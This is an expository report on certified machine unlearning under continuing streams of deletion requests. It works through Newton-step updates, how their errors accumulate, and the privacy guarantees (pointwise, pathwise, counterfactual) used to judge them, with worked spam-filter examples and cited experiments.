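# Machine unlearning under a stream of deletion requests: how errors accumulate and how they are limited

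## Deletion requests that keep arriving, and the one-step update

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular records from a machine-learning model trained on them, without retraining from scratch. It is usually needed when someone asks a company or research project to delete their data, as the law in many places now entitles them to do. These requests keep arriving for as long as the model is in use. This open-ended sequence is called a deletion stream, and it is harder to handle well than any single request.

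For example, a message service might filter spam with a small classifier fitted to 100,000 records, one for each user. Each week, about forty users leave and ask the service to delete their data. After a year, 2,080 records are gone and 97,920 remain. The service wants a classifier that looks as if it had been fitted to the remaining data alone.

Real streams look much like this one. The UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million participants, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on these records. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints an email in which the Biobank tells a research group that some participants have withdrawn since its last review and that the group may no longer use their data.

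### What stays behind when a record goes

Erasing a row from a database keeps it out of future models but does not change existing ones, as Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) point out in *Descent-to-Delete*. Training computes a classifier's parameters from all the records together, so each record's small effect on them remains after its row is erased.

Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, uses "lineage" to mean everything a system derives from a piece of data, and cites attacks that exploit it. In one, an attacker with a model for dosing the drug warfarin and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. This shows that private facts can be recovered from a trained model, but it is indirect evidence on deletion, since such an attack may draw on what the model learned about patients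 in general as well as on any one patient's record.

The obvious remedy is exact retraining, which means training again from scratch on the remaining data. The new model holds no trace of the deleted records, so exact retraining is the usual standard for judging faster methods. Even for small models, the retraining time adds up over a long stream of requests. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) trained a linear scene classifier on features of a million images in 124 seconds and corrected it for a deletion in 0.48 seconds. At those speeds, the message service's 2,080 requests would take about three days of computing by retraining and seventeen minutes by correction. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) mentions deep models that take several weeks and millions of dollars to train, so retraining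 them forty times a week is impractical.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning". They arranged training so that the model depends on the records only through a small number of sums. To forget a record, the system subtracts that record's term from each sum and recomputes the model from the new sums. A naive Bayes spam filter already has this form because it counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, to forget one bad sample took over a day, while Cao and Yang's subtraction method took less than a second.

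Few modern models reduce to a handful of sums, and most involve chance, such as random starting values or a random order of the records. Two retraining runs on the same data can then give different models, so there is no single retrained model for unlearning to reproduce. Ginart and colleagues therefore defined unlearning as exact if the updated model has the same probability distribution as a retrained one. They also framed deletion as an online problem, in which the indices of the records to delete arrive one at a time and the system must produce a model for the remaining data after each. For k-means clustering, they built two exact methods that ran on average more than a hundred times faster than the standard procedure.

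They noted in passing that one could relax the definition to require only that the two distributions be close. This is approximate unlearning, and much of the later work has focused on it. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) still divides earlier work into exact methods, which often split the training data so that a deletion affects only one small part, and approximate methods, which correct the model with gradient steps or similar techniques and run much faster. Neither kind is in routine use yet. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, judge current methods "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments".

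### Training as the search for a minimum

The approximate method that matters most here needs a little calculus. Let w stand for the classifier's p parameters. For each record i there is a loss ℓᵢ(w), a number that is large when the classifier with parameters w gets that record badly wrong. Training looks for the w that makes the sum of the losses small, together with a penalty on large parameters:

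F₀(w) = ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The penalty, whose strength is λ, stops the parameters from growing without limit to fit a few unusual records. The subscript 0 means that no records have been deleted yet.

The gradient ∇F₀(w) lists the p slopes of this objective at w, all of which are zero at a minimum. The Hessian is the p × p table of second derivatives, and it describes curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as w moves. An objective is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some fixed μ > 0 in every direction at every point, so its graph is a bowl with no flat stretches. When every loss is convex (it may have flat stretches but never bends downward), the penalty alone makes the objective strongly convex with μ = λ.

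A strongly convex objective with constant μ has exactly one minimum, so "the retrained model" is a definite point. The distance from any w to that minimum is at most the length of the gradient at w divided by μ. When w is the updated model, this distance is the parameter error, which nobody can observe without retraining. The gradient residual is the gradient of the objective on the remaining data, taken at the updated model, and a system can compute it directly. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, use this bound on the distance to decide when an update is close enough.

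### One record, one Newton step

Write ŵ₀ for the minimum of F₀, the model that the service has in hand, and suppose that user j leaves. The objective on the remaining data is

F₁(w) = F₀(w) − ℓⱼ(w),

and exact retraining would find its minimum, ŵ₁. With one record gone out of 100,000, ŵ₁ should lie close to ŵ₀. It is therefore reasonable to replace F₁ by the quadratic function that has the same value, gradient and Hessian at ŵ₀, and to minimise that function instead, which takes only linear algebra.

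The gradient of F₁ at ŵ₀ is ∇F₀(ŵ₀) − ∇ℓⱼ(ŵ₀). The first term is zero, since ŵ₀ is the minimum of F₀. What remains is −gⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the departing record's own loss. With H for the Hessian of F₁ at ŵ₀, the approximation for a step d reads

F₁(ŵ₀ + d) ≈ F₁(ŵ₀) − gⱼᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

The right-hand side is smallest where its gradient in d, which is −gⱼ + Hd, equals zero. That gives d = H⁻¹gⱼ, and the updated model is

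w₁ = ŵ₀ + H⁻¹gⱼ.

This is the one-step update. It takes only the first step of Newton's method, which finds a minimum by repeating such steps until the gradient vanishes. The vector gⱼ points in the direction that increases the loss on the deleted record, so the step undoes that record's effect on the parameters during training. The factor H⁻¹ sets the step's length, making it shorter in directions where the remaining records constrain the parameters more tightly.

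Guo and colleagues derive the same formula with a penalty proportional to n, and deleting a record also removes its share of the penalty, λŵ₀. Most of the computation goes into the Hessian. Forming it takes on the order of np² operations, which the system can do before any request arrives, and inverting it takes about p³.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, the records are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the loss on a record y is ½(w − y)², and there is no penalty. The total loss is smallest at the mean, w = 5. If the 9 is deleted, its gradient at 5 is 5 − 9 = −4, the two remaining records have a total curvature of 2, and the step is −4/2 = −2. The updated w is 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4.

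The answer is exact, as it always is for least squares, in any number of dimensions. The loss ½(xᵢᵀw − yᵢ)² has the Hessian xᵢxᵢᵀ, which does not depend on w. The objective is therefore quadratic and equal to its own quadratic approximation, so one step reaches ŵ₁. Least squares also belongs to Cao and Yang's family, since its solution depends on the records only through the sums of xᵢxᵢᵀ and xᵢyᵢ.

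The influence function is similar to this step but uses the Hessian of F₀ instead of F₁'s. It takes less computation because the same inverse works for every possible deletion, but it ignores how removing the record changes the curvature. In the example, it would divide by 3 and give 3.67. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compared the two methods on five classification datasets, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training records at a time. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the Newton step closely matched the refitted model. This agrees with what the statistician Daryl Pregibon observed in 1981, when he used the Newton step to estimate how a logistic regression would change without one of its observations.

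### Why logistic regression leaves a remainder

Spam filters predict yes or no, and the usual linear model for that is logistic regression. It turns a score s = xᵀw into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The Hessian of its loss on one record is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) xxᵀ, which depends on w through s. The factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) is 0.25 at a score of 0, 0.105 at a score of 2 and 0.018 at a score of 4. Because the curvature changes with w, a step that relies on the curvature at its starting point will miss the minimum slightly.

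The size of the error left by a one-step update depends on n, the number of training records. Suppose a filter has a single parameter, the baseline score w, fitted without a penalty to ten messages, eight of them spam. Training gives σ(w) = 0.8, so w = 1.386. Then one of the two legitimate messages has to be deleted. Retraining on the remaining nine would give σ(w) = 8/9 and w = 2.079. For the Newton step, the deleted record's gradient is 0.8 and the remaining curvature is 9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.44, so the parameter moves by 0.556 to 1.942. The updated filter estimates the share of spam at 0.875, compared with 0.889 after retraining. The parameter error is 0.138 and the gradient residual is −0.129.

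With 1,000 messages in the same proportions, the error after one deletion is about 0.0000075. Increasing the data a hundredfold reduces the error by a factor of more than ten thousand.

A short calculation explains this. The gradient of F₁ starts at −gⱼ and changes along the step by H̄H⁻¹gⱼ, where H̄ is the average Hessian between ŵ₀ and w₁. The residual at the end is therefore

∇F₁(w₁) = (H̄ − H) H⁻¹gⱼ.

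The residual is the product of the step's length and the change in curvature along the step. Both are small, and the change in curvature is roughly proportional to the step's length. (Guo and colleagues use the Hessian at one intermediate point instead of the average used here. The average is safer with several parameters, but their bound holds either way.) For losses with bounded gradients and smoothly varying curvature, Guo and colleagues prove that the residual is at most a constant divided by λ²(n − 1). Their objective has curvature of at least λ(n − 1), and dividing the residual by this curvature gives a parameter error that falls as 1/n².

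That bound is a worst case and is usually far too large. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives a sharper rate for logistic regression on Gaussian features. If one step removes k randomly chosen records together, the average parameter error scales as kp/n², up to logarithmic factors. If the message service's model has 50 parameters, the error for a single deletion is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that k and p are both much smaller than √n, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect no sudden change beyond that range.

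In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, however, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) find that when a model has about as many parameters as records, a single Newton step is unreliable even for one deleted record, because the noise needed to hide its error also spoils the predictions. They find that two steps are enough. Shang and colleagues study the same regime with a different kind of noise and a slightly weaker guarantee, and need only one step in their most lenient setting. Whether one step is enough therefore depends on the model, the dataset and the guarantee together.

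### When is a small error small enough?

An update can have a very small parameter error and still reveal that a deleted record was once in the data. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy regression in which each record has a feature that is zero for all other records, and so has its own parameter. If a record was never in the data, the regularization penalty holds its parameter at exactly zero. If an unlearning method leaves the parameter at 0.0001 instead, anyone who looks at the parameters can tell that the record used to be present.

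The cure is to add random noise that drowns the remainder, and then to compare distributions, as Ginart and colleagues had done. Two random outputs X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event S,

P(X ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(Y ∈ S) + δ,

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The definition comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can give away about one person. Here X is the model after unlearning and Y is normally the retrained model, both with their noise. The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ is a small allowance for rare outcomes in which the ratio is worse. Certified unlearning is unlearning with a proof that this condition holds.

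Suppose the retrained filter, noise included, marks a message as spam with probability 0.20. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the unlearned filter must mark it with a probability between 0.181 and 0.221. With ε = 1, a value that Guo and colleagues use in several experiments, the range is 0.074 to 0.544.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a released filter was retrained or merely updated. Leaving δ aside, the observer can become at most 52.5% sure of either answer when ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure when ε is 1. The 73% limit still gives some protection, though a departing user might want a tighter one.

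### The second request

So far, this report has considered a single update that starts from a perfectly trained model. In a stream, each request removes more of the data that earlier requests left. A request may cover a single record or, as *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) allows, everything that belongs to one user or organisation. The update for request t turns wₜ₋₁, the model from the previous update, into wₜ. Cianfarani and Cohen define the process round by round in this way, and Mercuri and colleagues note that after the first request an update mechanism may be working on its own earlier output.

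The derivation of the Newton step does not quite cover that case. It dropped the term ∇F₀(ŵ₀) because the gradient is zero at a minimum, but the second update starts from w₁, which is not the minimum of F₁. In the ten-message example, the slope at w₁ is −0.129. The service could restore a true minimum by training to convergence again before each request, but it set out to avoid that computation.

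Shang and colleagues conclude that a guarantee for one deletion is not enough to understand a long series of them. After a year, the service's filter is the product of 2,080 updates, each starting from the result of the one before. Any one of these updates, applied alone to an error-free filter, would have left an error too small to matter. The central question about deletion streams is whether those errors have added up, levelled off or died out by then.

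## What counts as a correct result after many deletions

A service must define a correct filter before it can judge whether 2,080 small errors are too many. The usual standard is exact retraining on the remaining data, but this leaves four questions open. Must the updated parameters be close to the retrained ones, or must the two models be impossible to tell apart? Does the guarantee cover each release alone, or all releases together? May the service keep unreleased parameters for its next update? Must the result resemble a model trained without any of the deleted records, or only one trained without the latest group? Methods with the same ε often differ on these points, and then their guarantees are not comparable.

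Dₜ is the data remaining after request t, ŵₜ is the model that exact retraining on Dₜ would give, and wₜ is the updated model. The release Rₜ is wₜ plus release noise, and R̂ₜ is ŵₜ plus noise of the same kind.

### Close parameters or indistinguishable releases

The simplest promise limits the parameter error:

‖wₜ − ŵₜ‖ ≤ τ, for some small τ.

In the toy regression of Guo and colleagues, a leftover weight of 0.0001 reveals a deleted record, so no τ above zero is safe by itself. The gradient residual also reveals the record because, however small it is, it points along the one parameter that belongs to that record.

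The alternative is to require that Rₜ and R̂ₜ be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Suppose the release noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every parameter. The two releases then follow the same bell curve around two different centres, and how well anyone can tell them apart depends only on the ratio

μ = ‖wₜ − ŵₜ‖ / σ.

With a leftover error of 0.0001 and σ = 0.00034, μ is about 0.3. An observer who sees one release, and initially considers updating and retraining equally likely, can then guess which produced it at most 56% of the time. This limit is Φ(μ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without noise, the observer would always guess correctly. A small error is therefore useful because the service can hide it with little noise. The scale μ comes from Gaussian differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy.

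### Each release alone or the whole sequence

The message service sends out a new filter after every request, so an observer may collect many of them. Shang and colleagues distinguish two promises. A pointwise guarantee says that, for every t from 1 to T,

Rₜ and R̂ₜ are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

A pathwise guarantee says that

(R₁, …, R_T) and (R̂₁, …, R̂_T) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each output meets the pointwise guarantee, but the outputs together reveal a deleted record. A system holds records written as strings of bits. Its "training" ignores the data and outputs a random string z. When someone asks it to delete the record x, it outputs z ⊕ x, the string that has a 1 wherever z and x differ. If z is 0110 and x is 1011, the system releases 0110 and then 1101. Each string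 on its own is uniformly random, exactly as a retrained output would be, so the pointwise guarantee holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But anyone who has both strings can recover the deleted record, 1011, by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match.

The pathwise formula excludes this behaviour, but Shang and colleagues start their sequence after the first deletion. If the system keeps combining its last release with each newly deleted record, their definition therefore rules out the leak only from the second deletion on. To rule it out at the first, the sequence would also have to include the original model. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* makes the same distinction, calling the two kinds of guarantee "marginal" and "joint", and notes that a marginal guarantee does not limit what several answers jointly encode about the past.

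A pointwise guarantee is enough if nobody can ever hold two releases. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, by Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, explicitly assumes that the owner withdraws the old model when a new one comes out, so nobody can query it any more. This might be possible if a company runs the model on its own servers, although users can still save the old model's answers. But if a company installs spam filters on people's phones, it cannot ensure that nobody queries an old version. The pathwise guarantee suits that case better but needs more noise in each release.

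Even a pathwise guarantee ensures only that the releases reveal no more than a sequence of retrained models would, and retrained models can reveal a great deal. If a service publishes an exact sum before and after Alice leaves, anyone can subtract one from the other to get Alice's number. Deletion can also expose people who stay. Suppose five people report their ages as 21, 34, 40, 52 and 67, and a service publishes the median, 40. The 67-year-old then asks for deletion. Cohen and colleagues define the median of an even number of records as the lower of the two middle values, so the new median is 34, the age of someone who did not request deletion.

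To show that the problem is not specific to the median, which always reveals somebody's exact value, Cohen and colleagues construct a task that a differentially private algorithm can safely perform once. The dataset mixes ordinary records with marker records, and the number of markers determines which batch of counting questions about the ordinary records the system answers. An attacker who owns the markers deletes them one at a time, and each retraining produces answers to another batch. The combined answers let the attacker reconstruct almost every ordinary record. The number of markers needed can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The construction is artificial, and nobody has shown that an ordinary spam filter behaves this way, but it proves that even exact agreement with retraining does not guarantee privacy.

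*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* requires that answers follow the surviving data as if the deleted records had never existed, and that the whole sequence of answers satisfy differential privacy. For sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering, it achieves both with asymptotically no more error than privacy alone requires. For counting distinct items, it proves that meeting both requirements forces large errors, even on easy data. Most certified unlearning methods guarantee only closeness to retraining, and the rest of this section uses that narrower goal.

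### What the service may keep between requests

To release a noisy model, a service first computes a cleaner one. Neel and colleagues asked whether it may keep the clean version as the starting point for the next update. Let U stand for the update, which also has access to the data and the request. If the service may keep a hidden state, it computes

wₜ = U(wₜ₋₁), Rₜ = wₜ + noise.

If it may not, it has to start again from what it released:

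wₜ = U(Rₜ₋₁), Rₜ = wₜ + noise.

Neel and colleagues call the second kind "perfect" unlearning, which is slightly misleading because the result still only approximately matches retraining. They call it perfect because everything the service stores about the model meets the guarantee, so a thief who copies the stored model learns no more than the public does. If the service keeps a hidden state, people also have to trust it to keep that state secure.

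A deleted record can also leak through later releases, even if nothing is stolen. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, prove that for every ε > 0 there is an algorithm that meets the pointwise guarantee yet reveals a deleted record to anyone who sees enough of these releases. For example, suppose the record is a single bit, the service secretly keeps it, and every later release includes a coin flip that agrees with the bit 52.5% of the time. A system retrained without the record would flip a fair coin. Probabilities of 0.525 and 0.5 are close enough for ε = 0.1, so each release meets the guarantee. After 2,080 releases, a majority vote over the flips recovers the bit with about 99% probability.

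A pathwise guarantee with a small ε would exclude this, since 2,080 slightly biased flips look quite different from 2,080 fair ones. Chourasia and Shah prefer to forbid the hidden state. If the service carries forward only its last release and the remaining data, then after request t the deleted record can influence later models only through Rₜ. Further processing of Rₜ cannot make it more revealing, so the guarantee for that one release covers every later release too. (This assumes that the later requests do not themselves depend on earlier releases.)

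The protection does not cover models released before the deletion. The bit-string system above keeps only its last output, yet it still leaks information to anyone who sees one release from before the deletion and one from after. Forbidding hidden state and requiring a pathwise guarantee are therefore separate decisions, and a cautious service may want both.

Unlearning without a hidden state, called perfect unlearning, takes more computation because each update starts from a noisy release and must first undo the noise. For strongly convex objectives, Neel and colleagues use a fixed number of gradient steps per request when a hidden state is allowed. Without one, that number must exceed a certain minimum, and they add a term for the t-th request that grows as log log t, which is hardly noticeable in practice. For objectives that are convex but not strongly convex, their technique gives no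 useful method for perfect unlearning.

Shang and colleagues count Newton steps instead, for models with about as many parameters as records. These are the largest numbers of steps per deletion that their method needs:

| | Pointwise guarantee | Pathwise guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state allowed | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden state forbidden | 2 | 3 |

They also prove that, with their update rule and noise levels, none of these numbers can be lower in the worst case. The results hold with high probability over a particular kind of random dataset with Gaussian features, so the table is not guaranteed to apply to a service with unusual data. In that setting, the strictest combination takes only three steps, compared with one for the most lenient.

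### Which model the result should resemble

So far the standard has been a retrained model, but other models are also free of a deleted record. Chourasia and Shah point out that a service which answers every request with the same untrained model has certainly deleted everyone's data, although that model is useless and fails any test of resemblance to retraining. Under their definition, the reference can be anything that someone could compute without the deleted record. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé propose one such reference.

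Let A be the training algorithm, D₀ the original data and Gₜ the group of records that request t removes. Under the cumulative reference, which most work on deletion streams has used since Ginart and colleagues introduced it, Rₜ must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from

A(D₀ ∖ (G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₜ)),

a fresh model trained without any of the deleted groups. Under the counterfactual reference, Rₜ must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the model that the service's own procedure would have produced if Gₜ alone had never been in the data. That imaginary run starts from A(D₀ ∖ Gₜ) and handles requests 1 to t − 1 just as the real run did, with Gₜ absent throughout. Request t then arrives as an empty request of the same size, which triggers the usual update but removes nothing.

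Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe leave the message service in that order. When Chloe's request comes, the cumulative reference is a filter retrained without all three. The counterfactual reference is a filter trained without Chloe, then updated for Ana, updated for Ben, and given an empty update. It may still contain traces of Ana and Ben. Benarroch and colleagues prove that it contains no trace of Chloe if the service keeps no hidden state and its updates depend on the requests only through public facts, such as their number and sizes.

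They argue that the cumulative reference is needlessly strict when people leave independently of one another. By request t, the reference omits every record deleted so far, and the service must hide this growing difference from the original training set with more noise or more computation. The effect is clearest for a service that trains its filter with differential privacy and then does nothing when requests come in. Suppose its filter is indistinguishable, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, from one trained without any single record. The standard bound for k missing records is then kε, which is 0.01 for the first person to leave, 1 for the hundredth and 20.8 for the last of the year. A bound of 20.8 would allow the probabilities to differ by a factor of a billion. Yet the filter never changes, and it reveals no more about the last person than about the first. Under the counterfactual reference, the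 bound is 0.01 for everyone.

The argument is weaker against methods that move towards the retrained model at every request. The method of Neel and colleagues, when it keeps a hidden state, meets the cumulative standard with the same noise and the same number of steps each time. Benarroch and colleagues ran the version without hidden state on fifty single-record deletions, and the number of steps barely grew, from 339 for the first to 344 for the last. Each deletion still took more than half as much computation as retraining, whereas Benarroch and colleagues' own algorithm, CoSU, took five steps under a different guarantee.

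The less demanding standard also guarantees less. Each certificate stays valid as later requests come in, so after a year the filter has 2,080 certificates, one for each person who left. They establish that the filter is indistinguishable from one made without Ana and from one made without Ben, but not from one made without both. If each of a hundred departed users still shifts the release by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, all in the same direction, every individual certificate holds with μ = 0.1. But the release is then ten standard deviations from a model trained without any of the hundred users' data, and an observer could tell the two apart with near certainty.

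The counterfactual guarantee covers what Ana wants to know, which is what the filter still reveals about her. But a regulator who orders a company to remove everything it took from a certain source needs a guarantee about the source as a whole. If the company spread the removal over many requests, the separate certificates for those requests do not provide that guarantee.

### One user, several requests

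The counterfactual run keeps all the other requests in place, which makes sense only if people would have sent them anyway. When employees leave together because their employer cancelled a contract, the other requests might not exist in a world without the first employee's data. Benarroch and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a second request arrives if and only if a certain group is in the training set. The public number of requests then reveals whether the group was there, and adding noise to the model cannot hide this. Requests are most clearly linked when one person deletes their records a few at a time.

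Benarroch and colleagues tested what happens if a service treats such requests as independent. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 22,460 images by 200 writers. One target user was then deleted, either in one request or in two, four or eight consecutive ones, and each request received its own certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 1/22,460. On the scale introduced above, that certificate allows μ of at most 0.296, or 56% correct guesses. (The limit of 73% given earlier for ε = 1 applies to an observer's confidence after the most revealing outcome, whereas 56% is an average over all outcomes.)

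The target was a user close to a worst case, with 16 identical copies of one image, all with the same wrong label, so that their effects on the model were large and pointed the same way. The researchers ran the whole procedure 1,024 times with this user in the training set and 1,024 times without, using the same schedule of requests. Their attacker knew the algorithm and everyone else's records, saw the parameters of the final release, and had to decide whether the target user had been in the training set.

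The attacker first ran the procedure without noise, once in each version. The difference between the two resulting models gives a direction in parameter space, and the attacker scored each real release by how far it lay along that direction. The measured μ is the gap between the average scores of the two kinds of run, divided by the scores' standard deviation. If the scores are Gaussian and the user has the certified protection, the measured μ cannot exceed 0.296, apart from sampling error. The last column below uses the formula Φ(μ/2) to convert each level of μ into the share of guesses that are correct.

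| Requests used to delete the user | Measured μ | 95% interval | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.46 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.65 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.81 to 1.00 | 67% |

When the user's data was deleted in one request, the estimate stayed within the certified level. With two requests the estimate was above that level, although the interval still included 0.296, and with eight it was about three times the level. An attacker who saw only the model's loss on the target's images, and none of its parameters, distinguished the two kinds of run about equally well.

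The rise occurs because CoSU adds noise in proportion to the size of the current request, so a request for two images gets about an eighth of the noise that a request for sixteen would. Each of the eight requests leaves a small remainder, and the remainders add up because the images are identical. The updates shrink the older remainders somewhat, which fits with the measured level rising about sixfold instead of eightfold.

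Most people are at less risk than this target. For an ordinary writer with 101 images, the measured level was between −0.02 and 0.14 in all four arrangements, below the certified limit even with eight requests. Their images affected the model much less than the worst case the noise has to cover. But a guarantee is supposed to hold for unusual people too, and it failed for them when the requests were split.

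A service can fix this by merging linked requests that arrive together into one. If they arrive at different times, it can certify them jointly against a training run that excluded the whole linked set. Joint certification needs more noise. For a long series of equal requests, Benarroch and colleagues find that the noise rises by a factor of 1/(1 − cᴷ), where K is the number of corrective steps per request and c is the factor by which each step multiplies the remaining error. With the values from their experiments, the noise is about 10.6 times as high for five steps and 1.6 times as high for 51.

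Both repairs require the service to know which requests belong together. It can easily link several requests from one account, but it may be unable to tell that forty strangers left in the same week because they had read the same news story. The cumulative reference doesn't require this knowledge, because it treats all the deleted records as a single group.

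## Why errors grow when updates correct only for the deleted records

Whichever guarantee a service chooses, the noise it needs depends on how far its updated model is from the model that exact retraining would produce. That distance depends on where each update starts. A chained update starts from the model the previous update produced, while a restarted update always starts from the original model and removes all records deleted so far. Both methods correct only for the deleted records, and their worst-case error grows with the number of deletions, though for different reasons.

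### Starting from the last model

Guo and colleagues use chained updates. When user j leaves at request t, the service computes gⱼ, the gradient of that user's loss at wₜ₋₁, and H, the Hessian of the objective on the remaining data at the same point. (With their penalty, gⱼ includes the record's share of it.) The update is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + H⁻¹gⱼ.

This is the same formula as for a single deletion, but wₜ₋₁ is no longer a minimum. Let rₜ be the gradient residual after request t. Before the step, the gradient of the new objective is rₜ₋₁ − gⱼ. The step adds H̄H⁻¹gⱼ to it, where H̄ is again the average Hessian along the step, so

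rₜ = rₜ₋₁ + (H̄ − H)H⁻¹gⱼ.

The last term is the error a one-step update leaves even in a perfectly trained model. The old residual, rₜ₋₁, carries over unchanged because the step cancels only gⱼ.

In the ten-message filter, the first deletion left w = 1.942 and a residual of −0.129. Suppose one of the eight remaining spam messages is deleted next. Retraining on the other seven and the one legitimate message would give w = 1.946, so the current value happens to be almost exactly right already. The chained update still lowers w by 0.143 to 1.799, because the deleted message has a gradient of −0.125 and the remaining curvature is 0.878. The residual is now −0.136, the sum of the old −0.129 and a new −0.007.

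The two residuals have the same sign even though the steps went in opposite directions. To a good approximation, a step d leaves a new residual of ½F‴d², where F‴ is the third derivative of the objective, and squaring d removes its sign. With several parameters, a step and its exact opposite also leave nearly the same residual. Residuals in a long stream can still cancel if the third derivative changes sign along the way, but they don't cancel just because some deletions push the parameters up and others push them down.

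Guo and colleagues prove that the total grows at most in proportion to the number of deletions. Let b be an upper bound on the residual that one deletion leaves in a perfectly trained model. They show by induction that, after T deletions,

‖r_T‖ ≤ Tb.

For T = 1, this is just the definition of b. Suppose it holds after T deletions, and tilt the objective by subtracting a linear term:

F̃(w) = F_T(w) − r_Tᵀw.

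The gradient of F̃ at w_T is r_T − r_T = 0, so w_T is the exact minimum of the tilted objective. The tilt does not change any second derivative. The next update is therefore the ordinary Newton step for deleting one record from a perfectly trained model, with F̃ as the objective, and it leaves a residual u no longer than b. Removing the tilt adds r_T back:

r_{T+1} = r_T + u, so ‖r_{T+1}‖ ≤ Tb + b = (T + 1)b.

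(Strictly, b rises a little as the data shrinks, by about 2% over the message service's year, and the tilt also loosens it very slightly.)

Guo and colleagues derive b = 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)), where C limits the length of any record's gradient, γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss changes, and λ is the strength of the penalty per record. Logistic regression has γ = 1/4 and C = 1 if no feature vector is longer than 1. With λ = 0.01 and n = 100,001, b is 0.1, so the bound is 10 after 100 deletions and about 208 after the service's 2,080. The curvature of the objective is at least 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000. Dividing the bounds by this curvature gives parameter errors of at most 0.0001 after one deletion, 0.01 after 100 and about 0.2 after the year's 2,080.

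When Guo and colleagues removed handwritten digits from a classifier trained on MNIST, the bounds they computed from the data were several orders of magnitude below the worst case, and the true residual was far lower than those bounds. The running total of the bounds grew in roughly a straight line, but any sum of similar positive terms does, so this is not evidence that the true residual grew the same way.

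### Removing a hundred records in one step

A service can also collect requests, add up the gradients and take a single Newton step for the whole batch. This requires one matrix inversion instead of a hundred. For a batch of m records, the worst-case bound of Guo and colleagues is

4γm²C²/(λ²(n − m)).

With the same constants, the bound is about 1,000 for a batch of 100 records, compared with 10 when the same records are removed one at a time.

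The residual can grow with the square of the batch size because a larger batch can increase both of its factors, the step's length and the change in curvature. If a hundred gradients all point the same way, the step is a hundred times as long and the curvature changes by up to a hundred times as much, so the residual can be ten thousand times as large. If the records are deleted one at a time, the curvature is recomputed after each deletion, so the residuals only add up. Guo and colleagues likewise attribute the larger batch error to computing the Hessian only once.

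A bound of 1,000 is worse than the bound for making no update at all. If the service did not update its model, the residual would be the sum of the hundred missing gradients. The same proof limits each of those to 2C, so the total could not exceed 200. With these constants, the batch bound exceeds the no-update bound for any batch of more than about 20 records. The Newton step may still work well on such a batch, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

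In practice, the gradients of a hundred deleted records seldom point the same way. At the original minimum, the gradients of all the records, including their shares of the penalty, sum to zero. In a random batch of m records, the gradients therefore largely cancel, and the length of their sum grows like √m instead of m. The error depends on the square of this length, so it grows in proportion to m, in line with the rate of kp/n² that Rubinstein and Hopkins proved for k randomly chosen records. Large batches are riskiest when the deleted records resemble one another, for example when a company withdraws everything it contributed.

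The error depends on the square of the step, so some records are also much harder to remove than others. In a one-parameter filter trained on 800 spam and 200 legitimate messages, for example, deleting a spam message with a gradient of −0.2 leaves a residual of −0.000075. Deleting one of the rarer legitimate messages, with a gradient of 0.8, leaves a residual of −0.0012. The error is sixteen times as large because the gradient is four times as large in magnitude.

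Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. They ranked handwritten 3s and 8s by the length of the update needed to remove each one. The ten longest updates were for oddly shaped digits and the ten shortest for typical ones, which they attribute to the model's tendency to memorise the details of outliers. They ranked the digits by update length rather than by the measured residual, but update length largely determines the bound on the residual.

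### Starting again from the original fit

A service can avoid inheriting old errors by never building on an earlier update. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, keep the original fit ŵ₀. If A is the set of all records deleted so far and F_A is the objective without them, the updated model is

w_A = ŵ₀ + [∇²F_A(ŵ₀)]⁻¹ Σ_{i∈A} ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ₀).

Each update is a single batch step, and the batch grows with every request. The order of the deletions makes no difference, and a poor update at request 10 does not affect the update at request 11.

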